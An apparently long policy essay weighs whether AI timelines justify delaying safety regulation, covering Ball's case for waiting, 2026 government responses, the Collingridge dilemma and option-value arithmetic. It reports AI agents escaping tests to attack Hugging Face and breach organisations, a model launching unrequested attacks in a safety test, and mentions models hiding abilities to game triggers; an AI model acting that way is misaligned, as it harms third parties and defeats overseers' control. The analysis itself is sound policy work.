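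Hallucination, the tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, is the obstacle that has held up best. He pointed out that nobody would ride in a self-driving car that was 90% accurate, and that a research system that built on its own fabrications would soon be useless. Models still fabricate, and when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, it warned that the results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors.

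Kannegieter said that overcoming these obstacles would take "new tools and more time". He was right about the tools, since the gains on ARC and in mathematics came largely from models trained to reason at length, but OpenAI released the first of those models only six weeks after his essay appeared. He may still be right about the date, since OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher, the core of Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI, is March 2028.

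He used the longer timeline to argue against nationalising AI companies, shutting out foreign researchers and banning certain large models, which governments might do in desperation if they believed the race would end in three years. He wrote that the delay did not mean the world shouldn't care, and he counted on using an extra decade for safety research and for building trust between governments. A law that makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents looks much more like the preparation he wanted than like the emergency measures he feared.

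### The best present case that AGI is distant

As of late 2026, the strongest evidence that powerful AI is still far off is the unreliability of current models, rather than their results on puzzles. METR estimated the length of task that Mythos can complete at 50% success to be at least 16 hours, compared with about three hours at 80%. The figure would presumably be lower still for an employer who needs tasks done correctly 95% of the time. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", yet people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours.

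Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, thinks AGI is about a decade away, partly because of the work needed to make AI reliable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that each further nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. He also said that models cannot keep learning from experience the way a new employee does. Yann LeCun goes further, saying in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

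Researchers are split on whether present methods are enough to reach AGI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were confident that current methods would do. But 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. These answers are consistent only if a fair number of respondents expect the breakthrough soon. The poll was small and conducted online, so the exact shares matter less than the pattern. The need for a breakthrough does not show that AGI is distant unless someone can estimate how long the breakthrough will take.

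The other main argument that powerful AI is far off is slow adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. If AI could already do most office work, its effects would probably be larger. But adoption also depends on law, habit and the cost of reorganising a business, so it is better evidence of when AI will transform the economy than of what a model can do for someone who wants to misuse it.

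OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, and he has the stronger case on most of the definitions in the table. Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form: AGI in the demanding sense is probably not here and may be decades off. But Andrew Ng spoke of hundreds of years when he made the argument in 2015, and Karpathy, one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines, now speaks of ten.

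### Harm without AGI

Premise 2, that catastrophic risks arrive only with powerful AI, is weakest on cyberattacks. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical", the top level of its scale, and restricted the model's full abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI has mixed motives in rating its own models, because a high risk rating also makes a model look impressive, but the government testers' results point the same way. The Next Web reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute had tested an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

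A model can have these abilities without being AGI under any definition in the table. Sceptics can fairly reply that defenders can use the same skills, and that simulated targets may be easier than real ones. Both points affect how much damage to expect, but neither concerns how far off AGI is.

The evidence on biological risk is mixed. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that both Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. These attempts show intent more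 than they show that the models helped.

The best experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work found no clear effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of real laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. Some had AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of the others. This supports the sceptics, because a model can evidently answer questions well without making a beginner competent in the lab. But those percentages represent only four people and five, and the researchers' pooled estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold improvement with AI, with a range from somewhat harmful to more than double. The models also dated from mid-2025, and the trial did not test trained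 biologists.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Insider.gr reported that other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. None of these incidents was a catastrophe by the standard of laws such as SB 53. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that loss of control is a problem only for future AI, since they involved models that companies were already testing in the ordinary way.

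Specialists do not seem to tie catastrophe to AGI either. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts, in an assessment by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, estimated that without more safeguards, AI has a 10% chance of causing over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. Most of the forecasts in the table give AGI only a modest chance of arriving that soon. The comparison is rough, because different people made the two estimates and $100 billion in losses is a much lower bar than a million deaths. AI researchers also worry more about misuse than about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In AI Impacts' latest survey, according to Portfolio, around 70% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in dangerous groups getting hold of tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for badly set goals.

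An AI takeover is the catastrophe that most plausibly has to wait for powerful AI, because a system would need broad competence to defeat human opposition. But even for takeover, the date of AGI may be the wrong one to watch. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. A system could do AI research very well and still fail the expert panel's test, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Anyone who dismisses the risk because the panel's date is 2050 would have to explain why AI research could not be automated decades before other office work.

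## What is the strongest case for waiting?

The strongest case for waiting depends on people noticing that models have become dangerous before those models cause a catastrophe, and on governments acting quickly once they notice. Dean Ball made this case in his 2024 essay for Hyperdimensional. If he is right, legislators lose little by waiting even if AGI is only a few years off.

### Ball's argument

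Ball argued that public policy is expensive, so people who propose a rule should be able to show that it is worth the expense, and that hunches about future models, including his own, can't show this. SB 1047 would not have applied to any model then available to the public. He thought that if evidence of danger did emerge, legislators could write a rule to fit the risks that had proved likely, and Congress would have a reason to act instead of a state. He also expected many other promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want to set a precedent for regulating them based on speculation.

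Supporters of the bill replied that by the time the evidence arrived, it would be too late. Ball answered that anyone who says this has to believe three things together:

1. Models will leap from doing no real harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which he put at roughly $500 million in damage.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled.
3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

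He found the leap fairly believable. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that became useful to hackers could quickly lead to a lot of harm.

He saw four ways such a model could be uncontrolled, and thought each was unlikely or beyond the reach of a state law. A developer could publish a frontier model for anyone to download, but only a fanatic would do so after spending billions of dollars on it. A company that kept its model private could control it poorly, but it can watch how customers use the model, and people who try to get around the safeguards leave a pattern. Open-source developers such as Meta could catch up and release something just as dangerous, but they have investors and a reputation to protect. Finally, a hostile government or terrorist group could build its own model, but the threat of a lawsuit from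 California's attorney general would hardly deter it.

Ball rejected the idea that governments would stay indifferent. During the pandemic they took control of much of economic life within weeks. The federal government could seize AI companies' computers and intellectual property under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry for national defence. California's legislature had already advanced SB 1047 a long way without any evidence that models were dangerous.

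He ended by conceding that if AGI is close and "radically new model capabilities are coming soon", the country might well need a different kind of policy. He deferred discussion of that case, and his position has developed since.

### Does the argument depend on a distant date?

None of Ball's three beliefs includes a date, though the concession makes it sound as though everything depends on a long timeline. He wrote that he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if clear evidence of danger came soon. He cited past "AI winters", when progress stalled, to show that AI's future was uncertain, and did not predict another.

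Ball's argument depends on how much time passes between the first convincing warning and the harm. Waiting would fail if models went from harmless to dangerous in three months, even if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. It might work if AGI arrived in 2028 after two years of obvious warnings. A short timeline is a problem for Ball mainly because it usually means fast progress, which leaves less time to act after the warning.

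Waiting to regulate can fail even if legislators care about the risks, because they may act too slowly. It can also fail without a sudden leap in AI capability, if the smaller steps toward a catastrophe go unnoticed.

Ball's list also makes the critics' position look less likely than it is. Someone can support a precaution without believing that the disaster will happen, if they think it is likely enough to matter. And the three beliefs are not independent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives a 50% chance to a leap, 30% to a loss of control and 20% to a government response that comes too late. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be 3%. But a government is more likely to be late if the leap gave it little warning and the model is already out of control. If the chance of a late response is 60% in that case, the chance of all three is 9%, which is still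 low.

### What 2026 showed about leaps and control

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. OpenAI's models went from "High" to "Critical" on the company's cybersecurity scale in seven months, near the short end of Ball's 6 to 18 months.

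Anthropic's handling of Mythos supports Ball, though. A private company found the dangerous ability in its own model, told the public about it and limited access. Anthropic first gave access to about 50 organisations and was expanding it to about 200 by June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The warning came before any catastrophe, as Ball had said it would.

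The summer's events are harder for Ball to explain. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the breaches by Anthropic's models were failures of control by closed developers, which is one of his four routes. But he had imagined customers with bad intentions, whom a company could monitor, and these incidents happened in the companies' own tests, with no customers involved. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's misconfigured tests dated back to April, so the public may have heard about some of the breaches three months late.

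Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026), an Italian news report, says that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations among those that had lost control of agents.

Ball could fairly say that these incidents were the warnings he had predicted, since none was a catastrophe. But he thought a catastrophe was unlikely partly because large, closed companies would know what their models were doing, and in 2026 they sometimes didn't know.

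### How fast did governments respond?

Governments were not indifferent, so Ball was right to reject his third belief. Their speed depended on whether they used existing powers.

| Warning | Response | Time taken | Compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Executive order on government testing, 2 June | About two months | No |
| Suspected way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, June | Commerce Department directive, 12 June | Three days after the model's release | Yes, under export controls |
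| Mythos and attacks that used AI | Illinois law, signed 6 July | Main duties start in January 2028 | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | White House accord, 29 September | Under three months | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | EU requests for information, October | About three months | Yes, under a law already in force |
| All of these | A federal statute | None by early December | |

The executive order asked developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days, and Tom's Hardware reports that one early version would have made the reviews mandatory. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) describes the order as a shift away from a hands-off policy. It also reports that President Trump postponed the signing in May because he didn't want to weaken the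 United States in its competition with China. The government responded quickly to the warning, but the race argument helped make its response less strict.

The Commerce Department's directive is the best evidence for Ball, who had written that a threatened government tends to "lash out aggressively". Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, a commentator's newsletter, Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It had to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. It couldn't do that selectively, so it shut both models down for everyone by 9:59 p.m. The government needed no new law to issue the order.

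However, Ball wanted governments to wait so that they could write precise rules based on evidence, and this directive was neither precise nor based on evidence. It gave no details of the risk. Anthropic called it disproportionate, and *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) described the alleged flaw in the safeguards as disputed. The directive also worked only because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. The government could not have switched off copies that people had already downloaded.

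New laws took much longer to bring into force. Governors signed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act that December, before Mythos existed, so both states acted without the evidence Ball was asking for. Illinois legislators did have that evidence, and the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Mythos and said that people had already used AI to attack a municipal water utility, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. But legislators also delayed its start from 2027 to 2028, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists audits, safety plans and incident reports among the duties that begin in January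 2028, nearly 18 months after the governor signed the law.

California's law came into force three months after the governor signed it. New York's will take about a year and Illinois' about a year and a half. OpenAI's two ratings were seven months apart, so if each law had been signed at the time of the first rating, only California's would have been in force by the second. That doesn't count the months that legislators spent debating California's law.

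The federal government's response to the Hugging Face attack was milder than its response to Mythos. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee it all. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". It adds that the White House seemed to have gone in the opposite direction from its June order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

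In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). So the voluntary standards will have come more than six months after the attack. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices by several AI companies. Its chairman has said he will enforce existing laws strictly, but has warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)).

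Congress has many proposals for regulating AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In November, Trahan began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*), but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

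The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump has objected to anything that could hold back the industry. Counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, Ball's outer limit of 18 months runs until October 2027, so Congress could still prove him right.

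The European Union's AI Act was in place before the incidents, which made it easier for the European Commission to start asking questions. In October the Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic under the Act, and by December it planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales.

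But the early law also has a gap, as Ball might have predicted. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts say it covers only models already on the market, whereas the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during tests, but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies may challenge that interpretation in court.

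### Did the evidence lead to better rules?

Ball expected legislators who waited for evidence to write better bills. Some of the 2026 proposals address the summer's failures. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's internal use of a model, as well as its release, if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking (Crowell & Moring).

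Yet many of the other ideas, such as outside audits and a way to shut models down, were already in SB 1047. Illinois has now adopted annual audits, and Representative Ted Lieu plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act. These ideas may have lasted partly because the same people are still writing the bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has just won a seat in Congress. Still, Ball said in 2024 that legislators were "stabbing in the dark", and after two years of evidence they want many of the same things. The evidence seems to have changed the number of legislators who support these rules more than the rules themselves.

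### A flawed bill or no bill

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, responded to Ball and two other critics in June 2025, while New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) calls himself sceptical of AI regulation in general. He was puzzled that these writers agreed that AI might soon cause large-scale disasters and that targeted rules were needed, but opposed the targeted bills that legislators proposed.

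Salib accepts many of their criticisms. The bills had vague terms, regulators would be short of money, and any fine or compliance cost would hurt small companies more than large ones. But he points out that almost every law has these problems. A critic who wants to reject a bill in favour of a better one should be able to describe the better bill and have some reason to think legislators will offer it. Salib thought most proposed AI legislation was horrible, so he expected whatever Congress came up with to be worse.

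Salib's predictions have a mixed record. He expected a worse law or none if these bills failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, which is worse only if you wanted the stronger duties that legislators had dropped. Salib was right that states would probably copy each other's laws instead of writing incompatible ones, since Illinois modelled its law on California's and New York's. He also predicted no federal action on AI safety any time soon. Congress has still not passed an AI safety law, but he was wrong about executive action, which affected Anthropic in June 2026.

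Salib's argument also depends on a timeline. He says that four years is "an eternity in the world of AI", and that many people close to the industry expect AI to be smarter than most office workers before then. Someone who expects slower progress would see less harm in holding out for a better bill.

### Warnings that people miss or misread

Ball assumes that the warning will be clear enough to act on, but Leicht doubts this in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. He was writing for campaigners of all kinds who expect a shock to win support for their policies, but his doubts apply equally to opponents of regulation who expect governments to know from a shock when to start regulating.

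One problem is that good safeguards can remove the small warnings. If they stop amateurs, the first people to get past them may be well-funded and determined, so the first harm anyone sees may be very large. Another problem is that nobody may realise AI was involved. A cyberattack carried out with AI can look like the work of unusually skilled criminals, and investigators may take years to find out where an engineered virus came from. Leicht also worries that the first big shock will be about something else, such as deepfakes or jobs, and that politicians will focus on that. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France finished in 1938 and Germany went round in 1940.

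The events of 2026 count against Leicht's claim that near misses don't change policy. Mythos hadn't caused a disaster, yet Mondaq credits its release, along with OpenAI's announcement of a similar system, with reshaping the Trump administration's approach. But Leicht also warned that a shock in one area would lead to improvements only in that area. The June order fits that warning, because the government's test for which models to review measures only their cyber abilities.

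His worry about tracing harm back to AI remains untested. We know which models attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI said they were its own, which a criminal gang would not have done. Ball's case for waiting depends on governments finding out about such incidents quickly. California already requires large developers to report critical incidents, and anyone who wants to wait for a warning before adopting stricter rules has a good reason to want that requirement everywhere.

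## Does the Collingridge dilemma favour waiting?

The Collingridge dilemma gives legislators about as much reason to act early as to wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to steer while people know little about its effects, and hard to steer once they know more. Dean Ball's case for waiting relies on the early lack of knowledge. It accounts less well for the later difficulty of steering, because a rule that legislators write after a warning may cost much more than the same rule written earlier.

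### What Collingridge recommended

Scholars often call the two halves of the Collingridge dilemma the information problem and the power problem. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that many researchers cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his account of how the power problem develops. In one of his examples, electricity planners feared shortages, so they forecast demand generously and built more large power stations. Consumers responded to the extra supply by using more electricity, which seemed to confirm the forecast, and energy efficiency continued to look like the riskier choice.

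Collingridge assumed that some decisions would be wrong, and he preferred decisions whose mistakes people could find quickly and correct cheaply. He didn't conclude that governments should control new technologies early, or that they should wait. He called the cost of correcting a mistake its control cost. When nobody could know that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since a failure would then waste less money. He also wanted society to keep several technical options available and to keep monitoring a technology after it was established.

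Collingridge applied this to high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. They were hard to correct because they involved long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

Frontier AI has most of these features, because a few companies train their models in enormous, specialised data centres. But a model is easy to correct while it runs only on its developer's servers, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed. Once its weights are public, correcting it is almost impossible. Collingridge's argument is therefore a stronger reason to worry about releasing weights than about launching a chatbot, however far off AGI is.

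Collingridge's test also applies to laws. A reporting requirement that expires after three years is much easier to correct than a licensing system with its own agency, staff and fee income.

Collingridge doubted that the missing information would become available on its own. He thought that experts who work for an industry tend to be optimistic about it, and that secrecy rules protect their claims from criticism. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. AI companies similarly hold most of the evidence about their own models, so legislators may learn little by waiting unless the companies have to report it.

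### How each side uses the dilemma

Opponents of early rules usually rely on the information problem, as Ball did in Hyperdimensional. An analyst in The Dispatch argues that when a new technology outpaces the law, governments should often wait and keep their regulatory options open. An essay on Lawfare adds that legal mistakes are hard to correct, so a badly aimed rule can divert investment long after the technology has changed. This is a version of the power problem in which the law, rather than the technology, becomes entrenched.

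Supporters of regulation cite the power problem. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) warns that AI is already entering critical infrastructure, where people may notice its harms only after serious damage. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. Border closures, for example, work best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Once it has spread, closures may achieve little, even with good data. This is a serious objection to waiting, but officials who close a border know that an outbreak has begun, whereas supporters and opponents of AI regulation disagree about whether a comparable danger has appeared.

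Critics of precaution have complained about this use of Collingridge for years. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) describes pre-emptive control as the dilemma's implicit solution, and complains that the scholars who want it rarely offer a detailed blueprint. The complaint about blueprints was fairer in 2018 than it is now, since SB 1047 was detailed. Many people do treat pre-emptive control as the dilemma's solution, but Collingridge's own solution was to make mistakes easy to correct.

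Waiting also doesn't produce information by itself. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into the economy. Those same steps entrench it, so an opponent of regulation who wants to learn from wide deployment has to accept some entrenchment.

### The option value of waiting

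Economists have worked out more precisely when it is better to delay a decision that is hard to reverse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a piece of land that someone can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. Nobody knows at first which use will be worth more in the second period, but this will be clear by the time that period begins.

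An owner who leaves the land alone can look at the answer and then choose. An owner who has already built can't. If E stands for the average over everything that might happen, the gain from being able to look first is:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts. The second is the result of choosing now, based on averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns something useless can still make the choice she would have made without it.

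Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in a 1994 book. If a firm can't reverse its investment in a factory, it may do better to wait and see which way prices move, even if building now would be profitable on average. Fisher shows that the two option values are mathematically the same, and stresses that postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting.

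Either side of the AI debate can use this mathematics, depending on which step it treats as irreversible. In the land example, development is irreversible, so option value is a reason for restraint. The Dispatch's analyst uses the version about companies but replaces the factory with regulation, so option value becomes a reason not to regulate yet.

Regulating and waiting can both be hard to reverse, and Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, modelled both for pollution. Money spent on complying with a rule can't be recovered, which favours waiting, while lasting environmental damage favours acting now. In the simplest version of his model, a government that faced no uncertainty would adopt a policy once the future harm from one more unit of pollution equalled the cost of preventing it. If it is uncertain how bad the harm will be, it should wait until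 the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If γ is 3, the harm has to be 1.5 times the cost, and if γ is 2, it has to be double.

Opponents of AI rules could reasonably cite this result, since it means that uncertainty raises the standard a costly, permanent rule has to meet. They could also cite the economist Charles Sims, who observes that a policy's sunk costs often matter more for its timing than irreversible environmental damage does. But in Pindyck's simplest model pollution does its harm gradually, with no tipping point, and Sims went back to the question to see what happens when there is an avoidable one. A catastrophe from AI would be more like a tipping point than gradual pollution.

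In climate economics, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly concludes that waiting can be the best policy if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action is worth paying extra for if learning is slow and tipping points could come fast.

The case for waiting also depends on how people learn about AI. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a firm, such as an AI company, that learns partly by letting time pass and partly by scaling the technology up. Scaling up reveals more about the technology's effects but risks committing everyone to something dangerous. In practice, governments that postpone rules are mostly letting companies learn by scaling up, whereas the usual argument for waiting assumes that time alone supplies the knowledge. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) summarises a result by Koh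 and Sanguanmoo that a speed limit that adapts gives the best worst-case guarantee when a government doesn't know how learning will happen. Such a limit is quite different from both a fixed threshold and no rule at all.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a technology has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will cause a loss of 100 unless a rule prevents it, and the rule costs 10.

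Acting now costs 10 whether or not the technology is dangerous. Never acting costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the rule. But legislators can also wait, find out whether the technology is dangerous, and pay for the rule only if it is. The risk is that the harm comes before the rule. If q is the chance of that happening with a dangerous technology, then:

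cost of waiting = 0.2 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 2 + 18q

If the rule always arrives in time, q is 0 and waiting costs 2. Acting now costs legislators 10, so the option value of waiting is 8. If the harm always comes first, q is 1 and waiting costs 20, the same as never acting. Waiting costs less than acting now when 2 + 18q is below 10, which means q is below about 0.44.

Suppose the technology becomes entrenched and the same rule costs 30 later, because companies have to rebuild products that people already depend on. Waiting then costs 0.2 × [100q + 30(1 − q)] = 6 + 14q, so it is the cheaper option only if q is below about 0.29. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result.

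| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting wins if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 2 + 18q | q is below 0.44 |
| The later rule costs 30 | 10 | 6 + 14q | q is below 0.29 |
| The later rule costs 50 | 10 | 10 + 10q | Never |
| Repeal recovers half the cost of the early rule if the technology proves safe | 6 | 2 + 18q | q is below 0.22 |
| The early rule fails one time in five | 14 | 2 + 18q | q is below 0.67 |
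| The early rule fails half the time | 20 | 2 + 18q | Almost always |

The fourth row quantifies Collingridge's advice. If legislators can cheaply undo an early rule, it is worth adopting even at a much lower risk that waiting would be too late. The last two rows help opponents of early regulation, since a badly aimed rule costs money and doesn't prevent the loss. But these rows overstate the case for waiting, because they assume that the later rule always works and that nobody repairs the early one.

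In the example, the choice depends on q, the chance that the lead time is longer than the warning time. The date of AGI doesn't appear in it. Suppose the warning time is equally likely to be anything up to three years. With a lead time of six months, q is about 0.17 and waiting is better. With 18 months, roughly the wait for the main duties in Illinois's law, q is 0.5 and waiting is worse. The break-even lead time is 16 months, or about 10 months if the later rule costs 30.

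A forecast can still matter indirectly. Anyone who is sure that no catastrophe is possible for 20 years can set q to zero this year and reconsider next year. That requires confidence about when AI could become dangerous, as well as when AGI will arrive, and cyberattacks already make that confidence hard to justify.

### Early rules that missed

The example shows that what early rules target matters as much as when they are made, and opponents have evidence that early rules can target the wrong thing. Leicht describes how the EU's AI Act fell behind the technology twice while officials were still working on it. The drafters first wrote rules mainly for deployed systems. When powerful general-purpose models appeared, they added a late provision with thresholds based on computing power and duties to meet before release. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for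 longer when answering, and to release models in frequent small updates, so officials had to make further adjustments in a code of practice.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They also think SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have gone out of date within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on.

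The DeepSeek example shows a gap in SB 1047's coverage more than a failure of the whole bill. The $6 million figure excludes the cost of earlier experiments, and the bill would still have covered the most expensive American models. A law that misses some dangerous models is less effective than intended, but it may do little damage, as with the Audio Home Recording Act, which became irrelevant.

Rules that keep working can do more harm than rules that become outdated. Winter and Bullock suggest that overregulation of nuclear power arguably kept cheap, clean energy off the market, and that the resulting air pollution probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. This is the strongest historical reason to fear an early rule, and it applies much better to licensing than to a duty to publish a safety plan.

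Legislators can reduce the risk that a law misses its target by letting an agency update the definitions. SB 1047 began with a more flexible definition of the models it covered. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them. If so, one of the bill's most dated features was there to make it predictable, and a more adaptable law would have frightened more of the companies that opposed it.

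Another solution is a conditional rule that legislators pass now but that takes effect only when AI reaches some measurable level. Leicht is sceptical because companies would not know when a vague trigger applied and might game a precise one, perhaps by having a model hide its abilities. He also thinks politicians get little credit for a law that has no effect for years. He concludes that nobody knows enough to pass comprehensive AI regulation, but he supports transparency rules and opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state laws, since governments might suddenly need to act.

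Waiting for better knowledge can also slow learning. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024), then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, warned that mature methods for managing AI risk could take decades to develop. He recommended working as software companies do, by releasing an imperfect version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. If he is right, an early rule produces some of the information that opponents want to wait for.

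Karnofsky admitted that this is harder for governments, because every change to a law is a new political fight. He suggested leaving the details of safety practices to companies and giving new institutes staff and money but few powers. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, have developed this middle position furthest. In *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty*, which the institute published in April 2026, they want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. They define transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

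They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks it will bring.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

The fourth assumption is about how long governments need to prepare. They need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and draft workable legal powers, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious may finish too late. Winter and Bullock therefore want requirements to report to government and publish safety information, outside audits, whistleblower protections, better security against model theft, and much more money for government testing and hiring. They note that the UK's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

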